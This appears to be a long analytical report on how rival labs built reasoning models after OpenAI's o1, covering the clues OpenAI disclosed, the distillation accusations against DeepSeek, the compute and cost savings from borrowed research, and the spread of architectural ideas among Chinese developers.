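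DeepSeek had been preparing for R1 for at least a year. It had used GRPO for V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. *DeepSeekMath* had eleven authors, most of whom became core contributors to R1. One of them, Junxiao Song, had proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, DeepSeek already had a working algorithm and a team that knew how to use it.

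## How did followers build reasoning models when o1's method was withheld?

OpenAI launched o1 on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Within six months, five other companies had released reasoning models. This is one of the best available tests of what followers can do when they know a capability exists but have no paper to copy. The test is imperfect because OpenAI gave some hints and sold access to the model's answers.

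### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), told followers several things:

- OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, in a process it called highly data-efficient.
- Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose steadily with more training, and also with more time spent thinking about each problem. OpenAI showed this in two charts, without numbers on the compute axes.
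- The model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one failed.
- On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

OpenAI published o1-preview's full reasoning on a few example problems. It didn't name the reinforcement-learning algorithm, explain how it scored the model's answers, describe the training problems or give the size of the base model.

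Customers could not read o1's raw reasoning, only a summary written by a model. OpenAI did reveal how many hidden tokens there were, because it charged for them. One reason it gave for hiding the reasoning was that it wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, which it said would work only if it didn't train the model to make its thoughts presentable. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage."

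### Who followed, and when

The table counts days from the launch of o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released in September.

| Date | Days | Developer and model | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | a chatbot with visible reasoning |
| 27 November 2024 | 76 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | open weights |
| 19 December 2024 | 98 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | access with visible reasoning |
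| 20 January 2025 | 130 | Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | a paper on the method |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek, R1 | open weights and a paper |
| 24 February 2025 | 165 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | access with visible reasoning |

DeepSeek (2024) announced its preview with a chart much like one of OpenAI's, in which the AIME score rose as the model reasoned for longer. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, the preview solved 52.5% of AIME problems, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. It outperformed the other models compared on three of six benchmarks. Two months later, R1 beat the full version of o1 on five of 11 benchmarks, again in DeepSeek's tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

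These are gaps between product launches, so they are weak evidence of when each company began its research. OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years before it launched o1, and the followers may also have started well before September.

### Early guesses about search and step-by-step rewards

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began trying to replicate o1 as soon as it came out and published its failures along with its results. The first part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers the work up to 8 October.

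The team started with the eight transcripts of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published. They ranged from 510 tokens for a safety question to 18,751 for a mathematics problem, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often marked a change of direction. Two doctoral students in mathematics mapped the structure of the mathematical reasoning. It looked to the team like a search through a tree of possible steps, in which the model backs out of a bad branch and tries another. The team concluded that it needed to build such a tree, along with a reward model that could judge every step in it.

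Building the full tree would have taken a lot of compute. With three options at each of ten steps, the last level alone contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps. Qin and colleagues therefore kept only a few promising steps at each level. The public reward model they tried could not judge steps reliably on hard problems, so they used OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 family, instead. They then wrote out a path through each tree, including some wrong turns, and had GPT-4o turn it into fluent text.

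This produced 327 training examples. Before this stage, one version of the team's 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Training on the 327 texts with wrong turns raised the score to 47.0%, while training on the same number of direct solutions from the same trees raised it to 38.6%, so the wrong turns evidently helped. o1-preview scored far higher on MATH, at 85.5%, though the team had never expected to match o1. The team also tried a loop of proposals and criticism, debates between models, and recording how people think through a problem.

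Qin and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath's base model. Shao and colleagues had developed GRPO on the same model and scored somewhat higher on MATH than Qin's team, though they used more worked solutions and a larger test set. The paper that described Qin's base model therefore already contained a method close to the one that later produced R1, but OpenAI's transcripts had drawn attention to search instead.

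More experienced researchers made the same guess. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Nathan Lambert, who led the work on Tülu 3, first pictured o1 as a complex system that searches over reasoning steps. By December he had changed his mind, and he argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that OpenAI could have built o1 with reinforcement learning on final answers, without a search tree or a reward for each step.

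Lambert's argument was about OpenAI's chart of accuracy against thinking time, which seemed to imply that OpenAI could set how much the model searched. He pointed out that a developer could draw the same chart without any search by asking the model each question many times, sorting the answers by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. He still thought OpenAI probably used other language models to find the error in a failed chain of thought and suggest how to continue. R1-Zero used neither search nor this kind of help from other models.

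In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1, still gave search a central place.

OpenAI has not published o1's method, so nobody outside the company can say that these guesses about o1 were wrong. But R1 showed that a developer can reach similar scores without search or step-by-step rewards. Moonshot AI's paper on Kimi k1.5, published the same week as R1's, reported much the same result from training without tree search, a value function or a reward model for steps.

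### Did the launch redirect effort?

Rumours about OpenAI's reasoning research, under the name Q*, circulated for almost a year before o1 came out. No competitor launched a comparable model in that time, but five did so less than six months after o1's release. The likely explanation is that the rumours left too much doubt about whether, and how well, the idea worked, and that o1's scores removed that doubt.

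Some followers were plainly responding to o1. The Shanghai team assembled after o1's launch. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) called QwQ "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work. In its January preprint, DeepSeek credits o1 as the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought.

OpenAI's researchers had not been sure that o1's method would work. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that the path to o1 "was never clear" and that much of the earlier research had come to nothing, but that the company's leaders kept funding the work. His colleague Hunter Lightman said he had less conviction at the start. Other companies with the same doubts were the capable but doubtful companies in the earlier model of feasibility. Their managers would have had good reason to use their chips for something else before o1's release in September 2024, and much less reason afterwards.

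Google and Anthropic released their reasoning models after DeepSeek, although they had far more computing power and learned about o1 on the same day. This order is harder to explain if the followers lacked only proof that such a model was possible, because the richest companies should then have come first. Perhaps Google and Anthropic needed more time for safety tests, or did not want to launch a reasoning model until they could make a good product of it. But DeepSeek may also have simply been better prepared.

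### How far did the hints narrow the search?

Jesse Hoogland's *o1: A Technical Primer* (2024) argued that OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities". OpenAI had said that it applied reinforcement learning to the chain of thought and that the process needed little data. These statements placed o1 within ordinary post-training, with no new architecture. Brown had also said that the model learned on its own to correct errors and change approach, which counts against methods that deliberately build in these habits.

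Drawing on a talk by the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, Hoogland described four ways to combine a language model with a verifier, which is a program or model that estimates whether an answer is right:

- **Filter:** have the model write many solutions, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them.
- **Evaluate:** train a reward model to score partial solutions, and use those scores in reinforcement learning.
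- **Guide:** use the scores to steer a search for better solutions, and train on what the search finds.
- **Combine:** splice failed and successful attempts into a single text that contains its own corrections.

The hints were clearly useful, since a company with enough chips could try all four, but they didn't show which to try first. Rush favoured the second, which DeepSeek found did not work well at scale. R1-Zero's training is closest to the first because it checks only finished answers, although the model also learns from the wrong ones.

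o1's benchmark results were a good clue to its method. The gains were largest in mathematics, programming and science, and people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary language tasks. One reader of the primer inferred that OpenAI had probably relied on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such problems turned out to be enough to train R1-Zero.

OpenAI's researchers also disclosed that reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning had worked better than having people write out their thoughts, according to Lambert's December post. Developers who believed this could have skipped human annotation, one of the four approaches the Shanghai team tried.

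OpenAI's chart of accuracy against training compute may have been the most valuable hint. Lambert and colleagues were already rewarding Tülu 3 for checkable answers in 2024. When they let this training run for longer than was useful for a general assistant, the model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. The chart gives a team that sees such odd behaviour a reason to continue the run, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, when it might otherwise reasonably stop.

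Readers also had reason to distrust the hints. Another commenter on the primer warned that a launch announcement is marketing, and that a phrase such as "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" might mean very little. The printed transcripts eased this worry because they show the model correcting itself, but OpenAI had chosen which ones to print. Lambert came to believe that OpenAI's publicity had led people towards the search theory. If he is right, some of what OpenAI disclosed slowed followers down.

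### Were followers already on the same path?

DeepSeek published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so it could not have taken the algorithm from o1. Other researchers had been working on related ideas even earlier. Qin and colleagues trace these ideas to STaR, a 2022 method in which a model trains on explanations it has generated. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) describes a four-year lineage behind o1 and R1.

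DeepSeek may have started work on its reasoning model before o1-preview was released. Sixty-nine days is very little time to pick an algorithm, assemble a team and train a model that outscores o1-preview on AIME.

Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek on X in January 2025 and wrote that its paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, which almost nobody else commenting on R1 did, and he had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. But his statement covered only "some" of the ideas, and he was judging from DeepSeek's paper, which could not show him what had prompted each experiment. Developers can also find an idea without copying it and still be helped by the news that it was worth looking for.

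GRPO's date is limited evidence that DeepSeek developed R1's method independently of o1. When DeepSeek published GRPO, it still relied on a trained reward model and short answers. It later gave up both for reasoning problems, and these changes matter more to R1's results than the algorithm does. DeepSeek has not said when it made them, and it could have done so after reading OpenAI's announcement. R1 is based on V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, so R1's main training runs probably took place after o1's launch.

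Most likely, DeepSeek had the team and the algorithm before September, and o1 gave it a strong reason to try much longer answers and training.

### Did R1 need o1's outputs?

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a different explanation, that DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work.

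It was possible to distil o1 by training another model on its outputs. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) stopped using reasoning trees and instead prompted o1 to write out long solutions, which partly made up for its hidden reasoning. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba on tens of thousands of these solutions. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

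They present this as surpassing o1-preview, but the margin is a single problem. *Scaling of Search and Learning* adds that the student had learned from o1-mini but did not come close to beating it. The copying also had side effects. A general-purpose model that the team trained on a selection of the same material sometimes output made-up search results as if it had used a search engine, and its score on one Chinese test of factual knowledge fell from 69% to 63%.

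Huang and colleagues finished on 22 November 2024, two days after DeepSeek released its preview, so the preview's early date is compatible with either distillation or a head start. They suspected that many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it. They scored several replication attempts for openness, and DeepSeek's preview received no points for data or methods, nor did Moonshot's earlier mathematics model or one from Skywork, another Chinese developer. Nobody could check these projects, but that does not show that they copied o1.

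Hiding o1's reasoning seems to have made its outputs less useful for training other models. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on examples with R1's full reasoning, and that model beat o1-mini on AIME 2024. Huang's student model was more than twice as large and still fell well short of o1-mini. DeepSeek also used many more examples, so the visible reasoning can't explain the whole difference.

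When *Nature* peer-reviewed R1's paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that the base model's training data included web pages containing AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely certain that R1 hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe could work without them. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

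DeepSeek did not release the training data, so the referees had to take its word for what was in it. The replications are better evidence because they do not depend on DeepSeek's honesty about its data. In one of them, ByteDance and Tsinghua's DAPO project, a Qwen2.5 model scored higher than o1-preview on AIME 2024. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 one week after o1-preview, too soon for o1's answers to have made up any meaningful part of its pretraining. However, the AIME 2024 problems had been public since early that year, so Qwen2.5 may have seen some of them. It may also have learned from older OpenAI models, whose answers were all over the web by then.

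A developer with a good base model could build a reasoning model without o1's outputs. Whether DeepSeek did so is a separate question. The AI-written text in V3's web training data probably made reinforcement learning easier, but it is hard to say by how much, because every strong base model of that period had been trained on similar pages.

### What remains unknown

DeepSeek's denial concerned R1, not the November preview, on which the company never published a paper. A developer in a hurry could have used some of o1's answers for a first version and then dropped them. The accusations American companies made against Chinese developers in 2026 mostly concern later models, so they add little to what is known about R1.

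OpenAI and DeepSeek have records that could settle much of this. OpenAI can see which accounts sent it large numbers of mathematics problems in the autumn of 2024, and DeepSeek must know when it first let a model write very long answers. If it did so before 12 September, o1 mattered less to DeepSeek than the timing suggests.

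## How much money and time does borrowed knowledge save?

DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the last steps of R1's training used less than $300,000 worth of computing on top of an existing base model. We can't confirm whether other people's research saved DeepSeek a lot of money, because neither company has published the necessary figures, which are what OpenAI spent on finding o1's method and what DeepSeek spent before its final runs. Other spending figures, many of them from documents for investors, give some idea of how much a follower could save.

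### How developers divide their research computing

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. At Denain and Wu's share of 9.6%, roughly $500 million of that went on the runs that produced released models and $4.5 billion on everything else.

The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. The assumption makes little difference, since the share for final runs would be about 8% with three years and about 12% with one.

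The cost of the final runs is much less certain. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained that model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply that training GPT-4.5 cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

Denain and Wu also point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while engineers look for bugs. If OpenAI's experiments got half as much work out of each chip-hour as its final runs, the final runs would make up 9.6% of the spending but about 17.5% of the calculations.

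Over a year, the two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing. Excluding their final training runs, they spent about $110 million and $190 million on exploration. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on exploration as either company. That ratio does not measure how much borrowed knowledge saved them, because OpenAI was building more capable models and paying for research on future ones.

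Newer figures do not separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

A follower that can skip experiments saves some of the salaries of the people who would have run them, as well as the computing. In filings covering parts of 2025, Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar of research computing, and Z.ai spent 39 cents. These figures include staff who were not researchers.

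### What DeepSeek's published costs cover

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a cost of $5.576 million for V3, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, because it covers only chip time. Many people nevertheless took it to be the price of developing the model.

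Training V3 used a cluster of 2,048 chips for about 57 days. DeepSeek also had other chips, and renting this cluster alone for a whole year at the same price would cost $36 million, more than six times the published figure.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the training of V3, the base model for both, and trials that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, which gave it the confidence to train at full size.

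V3's $5.6 million covers only its final training run, so it is better compared with the cost of training another model than with the billions that American companies spend in a year, which would make V3 look hundreds of times cheaper. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic had trained it about 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3. On those figures, DeepSeek's final run was several times cheaper.

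Some of that saving came from DeepSeek's own work. It did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, which it says nobody had shown to work in a model this large, and it wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data. V3 also has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek had refined that design, but the basic idea came from earlier published research.

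### Imitation in other industries

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long.

Costs varied widely around these averages. In half the cases, the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. In about one case in seven, the imitator spent at least as much as the innovator. Mansfield and his colleagues attributed these high costs to know-how that the innovator had gained by making related products and that was not in its patents.

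Their costs included building a plant and starting production, which a follower can't avoid, just as an AI developer can't avoid paying for a final training run. Research makes up a larger share of the total cost in AI, so a follower can save more. A developer that repeated OpenAI's final training runs from 2024 without the experiments would have paid about 10% of OpenAI's research computing bill. No real follower could skip all the experiments, because even with complete instructions it would have to test its software, data and chips.

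### GPT-3 and its copy

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities estimated costs for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3. The ranges in the table are his 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing for the project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
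| Total divided by final run | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper, mostly because of better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used and costs about the same to rent. If Meta got the full benefit, everything else, including two years of published knowledge, made the run only about 1.2 times cheaper. That is roughly what one would expect from a copy, because Meta built a model of the same size and knowing how to build it did not reduce the number of calculations.

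Cottier did not measure the total cost of either model, so the small drop in the ratio of total cost to final cost doesn't show that Meta needed almost as much trial and error as OpenAI. For both models, he assumed that a project spends two to five times as much on all its computing as on the final run, with three as his best guess. He based this on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. The ratios in the table are above three, probably because he multiplied ranges of values instead of single numbers.

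Cottier does mention one project, GPT-NeoX-20B, whose developers at EleutherAI recorded the split between preliminary work and the final run. Preliminary work took about a third of the chip-hours, so the total was only 1.5 times the final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply totals of about 10 times the final run for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and 4 for MiniMax. EleutherAI had copied many of GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for its own. But it had also learned a lot from training smaller models, whose chip-hours are not in the total. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the team had probably been a bit lucky.

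### Which costs knowledge can lower

Cottier also built a simple model of what a developer needs to spend on computing. Rearranged, it is

$$B = Q\,p \times \frac{K D}{U}$$

*B* is the total budget, *Q* the number of operations in the final run, and *p* the standard rental price per operation on a chip working at full speed. *K* is the ratio of the total budget to the cost of the final run, *D* the fraction of the standard rental price the developer pays, and *U* the fraction of full speed the chips reach. At 2022 rental prices for A100 chips, *Qp* for GPT-3's 3.14×10²³ operations was about $0.8 million.

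Cottier's example of a less experienced team has a *K* of 5, a *D* of 0.63 and a *U* of 0.3, so it needs $8.6 million. A top laboratory with its own chips might have a *K* of 2, a *D* of 0.3 and a *U* of 0.5, and would need $1 million.

Published knowledge can improve three of the terms. If a good paper lets the less experienced team avoid most failed experiments, and *K* falls from 5 to 2, the budget drops to $3.4 million. Better free software that raises *U* to 0.4 would lower it further, to $2.6 million. Chinchilla's scaling law reduces *Q*. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would equal GPT-3 with a third of the computing, which would cut the budget to about $0.9 million. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the budget would instead be $1.6 million.

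In this example, borrowed knowledge saves 80–90% of the cost. That figure depends heavily on the assumed fall in *K*, and nobody has measured how far a paper lowers *K*. Borrowed knowledge does not change *D*, which depends mainly on whether a developer owns its chips or has a long contract. Cottier was 70% confident that his model was broadly right, give or take a factor of two.

Cottier estimates a much smaller saving from publishing hyperparameters, which are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Publishing all of them for a model like GPT-3 would save a copier about 8% of the computing, he estimates, with a range of 1–20%. For Meta, that would be about $440,000. An industry researcher told him that finding good hyperparameters takes perhaps 10% of a project's computing. Cottier's own guess was 35%, and he gave the researcher's figure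 three times as much weight, which makes 16%. He then halved that because a developer without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models.

A cheaper method brings in new developers only if they have the skills to use it. After Chinchilla, Cottier thought about 100 more organisations could afford a model as good as GPT-3 within two years, but he reduced that to 20 once he allowed for the shortage of skilled people.

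### How fast catching up gets cheaper

Researchers also measure savings across the whole field and call them algorithmic progress. This progress lets a frontier developer get a better model out of the largest training run it can afford, and lets a follower match an existing model's performance with less computing. These two benefits can grow at different rates, because a new technique may help small models more than large ones, and because a follower has help that the pioneer did not have.

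In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a model to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, compares models that took different tests on a common scale. It found faster progress than earlier studies had, but its results were broadly consistent with theirs.

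The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has made an estimate specifically for catching up. It puts the yearly fall in the compute needed at 16 to 60 times, far higher than the older rate. If a frontier model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a follower could match it a year later with about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP at the older rate, or between 1.7×10²³ and 6.3×10²³ at MIRI's rates. Over four months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.4 at the older rate and 2.5 to 3.9 at MIRI's.

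None of these estimates isolates what followers gained from published research. They compare earlier models with later ones, whose developers had read more papers, made their own discoveries, collected better data and often trained on text from stronger models. Distillation makes a follower look more efficient in such a comparison because its total excludes the computing used to train the teacher model. The same problem affects Denain and Wu's analysis of MiniMax. The company's larger share for final runs might reflect lessons from other companies' papers, but Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

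The older estimate is less affected by distillation, since most of its data come from before followers could train on a frontier chatbot's answers. But the gap between it and MIRI's figure doesn't measure the effect of distillation, because the older estimate is based on how well models predict text and MIRI's on how well they do on tests. Developers can also raise test scores by choosing training data with the tests in mind.

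### What earlier code would have saved

Cottier's time estimates are easier to interpret, because each concerns one thing that a developer released or withheld. He guessed that if OpenAI had published its training code with GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (range one to six months) and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (range one to six weeks).

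The difference comes from the two teams' resources. EleutherAI's volunteers, most of them part-time, had worked on their code for more than a year. Meta had experienced engineers and needed about 11 weeks for the whole project. Neither team started from scratch, since both used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for spreading a training run across many chips.

Cottier thought that a lack of data, and of code for cleaning it, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. The group then published the dataset it had built, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

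Two weeks is short compared with the 23 months between GPT-3 and Meta's copy. About sixteen of those months passed before Meta's project began. Having the code could not have shortened the gap much unless Meta had delayed starting because it lacked the code. Cottier was also 90% confident that releasing code a year or more after a model would speed up the leading laboratories by no more than a month, because they already had their own code.

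### How far behind are open models?

For more recent models, Epoch AI has measured the lag between the best model of any kind and the first open-weight model to match it on a combined index of benchmarks. The lag averaged about three months from 2023 to October 2025 and has averaged about four months since January 2026. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities reach open models small enough to run on a personal computer in less than a year.

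These lags are short, considering that the leading laboratories were disclosing less and less at the time. Secrecy has evidently not given them a lasting lead on benchmarks, but it may still have slowed followers down. Followers had far more money, chips and experienced staff than in 2020, and without the secrecy they might have caught up in only one or two months. The series starts in the year OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details, so it has no earlier, more open period for comparison.

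The rise from three months to four could be an early effect of secrecy, but it could as easily come from the timing of a few releases or from frontier developers buying chips faster than followers can.

Lags between releases also understate how far ahead the leaders are. A frontier developer may use a model privately for months before launching it, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-3. The index may also overstate the abilities of followers' models if they were trained for its tests or on a stronger model's answers. And a four-month lag means a larger gap in ability when models are improving quickly.

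### What a six-month embargo can delay

Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some papers is longer than the average lag, but its effect depends on when the six months begin. Suppose researchers discover a method in January and the company launches a model that uses it in June. If the embargo starts at the discovery, the paper appears in July, only a month after followers first see the product. If it starts at the launch, the paper appears in December, after a follower with a four-month lag has already matched the model.

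In the second case, the follower did not need the paper to catch up, but the paper could still have saved it money. The follower may have reached the same scores with a larger training run, and if so, it will keep paying extra for each model it trains until it learns the cheaper method. An embargo can therefore raise a follower's costs without lengthening the lag.

### How secrets get out

Companies that withhold papers can still lose knowledge when their researchers leave. Wang and colleagues found that firms gain from hiring AI workers, and they checked this by comparing states that enforce non-compete agreements more or less strictly. These agreements stop people from moving to a rival, so they affect hiring without directly affecting a firm's productivity. The comparison supported the finding. An earlier study they cite, of ordinary computing staff, found that hiring from firms that invest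 heavily in technology brought in benefits worth 20–30% of what those firms earned on their own investment.

No one has made the same calculation for frontier laboratories, but their job offers show how much they value experienced people. Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million each in 2025. The lower figure is about 36 times the cost of V3's final run. Meta was paying for future work as well as knowledge of past work, but it probably would not have offered so much if it could have learned everything it needed from published papers.

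Rivals can also study the product, and its users show them which abilities are worth copying.

Independent discovery is harder to prevent, especially when the discoverers publish. Suppose five outside laboratories each have a 20% chance of finding and publishing a given method within six months. The chance that at least one does is 67%. If three of the five stop publishing, it falls to 36%. One laboratory's secrecy has little effect while several others still publish, but much more once most of them have stopped. Followers already publish methods of their own. DeepSeek published its attention designs, and Meta's researchers took two improvements in reinforcement learning from MiniMax.

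### What secrecy can still protect

Some of the most valuable knowledge never gets into a paper, even an open one. Engineers learn from experience which warning signs in a training run they can ignore. Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more to build something like GPT-3. The cases in which Mansfield and his colleagues found imitation as expensive as invention involved the same sort of know-how. Keeping papers secret protects this know-how only by making it harder for outsiders to learn.

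Small gains in efficiency are easier to hide than new capabilities, because customers may notice only a lower price. They are also worth a lot to the largest companies. If Anthropic had a private method that got 20% more work out of the $5.93 billion of computing it used for research and internal work in the first half of 2026, a rival without the method would have had to spend about $1.2 billion more on computing in those six months to keep up.

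How much a published method helps a developer depends on how many chips it has. Cottier thought that a lack of computing power had held back the developers following GPT-3 much more than missing ideas and data had. A developer with far too few chips cannot copy a frontier model even from a perfect description, so keeping the description secret does not slow it further. But if a developer has almost enough chips, a method that halves the computing needed helps as much as doubling its chips, and publishing that method could allow it to catch up.

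## Who publishes frontier methods now, and will they continue?

Developers behind the frontier, many of them Chinese, now publish most of the detailed accounts of large-scale training. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories first built their models on the weights and architecture of Meta's Llama. By 2026 they were building on one another's papers, and some Western developers were using those papers too.

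### Hyper-connections, from ByteDance to DeepSeek

In an ordinary language model, each layer adds its output to its input, so information has one direct path through the network. Defa Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance proposed a wider path in *Hyper-Connections* (2024). They reported that a small mixture-of-experts model reached the same loss 1.8 times as fast with this change.

The idea is to carry several versions of each token's vector, called streams, through the network side by side. Layer *l* computes

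$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + b_l\, F(a_l^{\top} X_l)$$

where *X* holds the streams, usually four. The weights *a* blend them into one input for the layer's main calculation *F*, the weights *b* share out the result, and the matrix *M* mixes the streams. The effects of *M* multiply from layer to layer. If every layer's mixing amplified the signal by 10%, sixty layers would amplify it about 300 times. DeepSeek's version allows no negative numbers in *M* and makes each row and each column add up to one, so every new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, which stops the amplification from building up.

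DeepSeek published this constrained version in *mHC* on 31 December 2025, after testing it in models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the largest model, ByteDance's original design amplified signals by as much as 3,000 times, compared with about 1.6 times for DeepSeek's. On a benchmark of hard reasoning puzzles, the ordinary model scored 43.8, the original hyper-connections 48.9 and the constrained ones 51.0. The two-point gap between the last two could be luck, but the difference in stability is too large for that. Using four streams made training 6.7% slower. DeepSeek then used the constrained version in V4.

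Alibaba may have taken the idea further in Qwen4-Max, its flagship model of November 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four gated channels where most models have a single shortcut between layers, and 328 billion "N-gram" parameters that store the results of frequently repeated calculations. DeepSeek had published a lookup memory for short sequences of words, called Engram, in January. Both Qwen4-Max features seem to resemble earlier work, but Deutscher credits no other developer with them, and the resemblance doesn't show where Alibaba got them.

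### DeepSeek's architecture in other companies' models

Moonshot AI is much clearer about how it used DeepSeek's work. Its technical report on Kimi K2 (July 2025) describes the model's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. The model uses the same latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. A Moonshot engineer later wrote that the company had tested many alternative designs at small scale and none had really beaten DeepSeek's.

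Moonshot did change the proportions, using more experts and halving the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. In its experiments, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5–1.2%, while 128 heads would have needed 83% more computation at a context of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot accepted the slightly higher loss because it wanted a model for long tasks with many steps.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts per layer | Attention |
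|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | latent |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 384 | latent |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 128 | latent |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 256 | latent, with DeepSeek's sparse selection |

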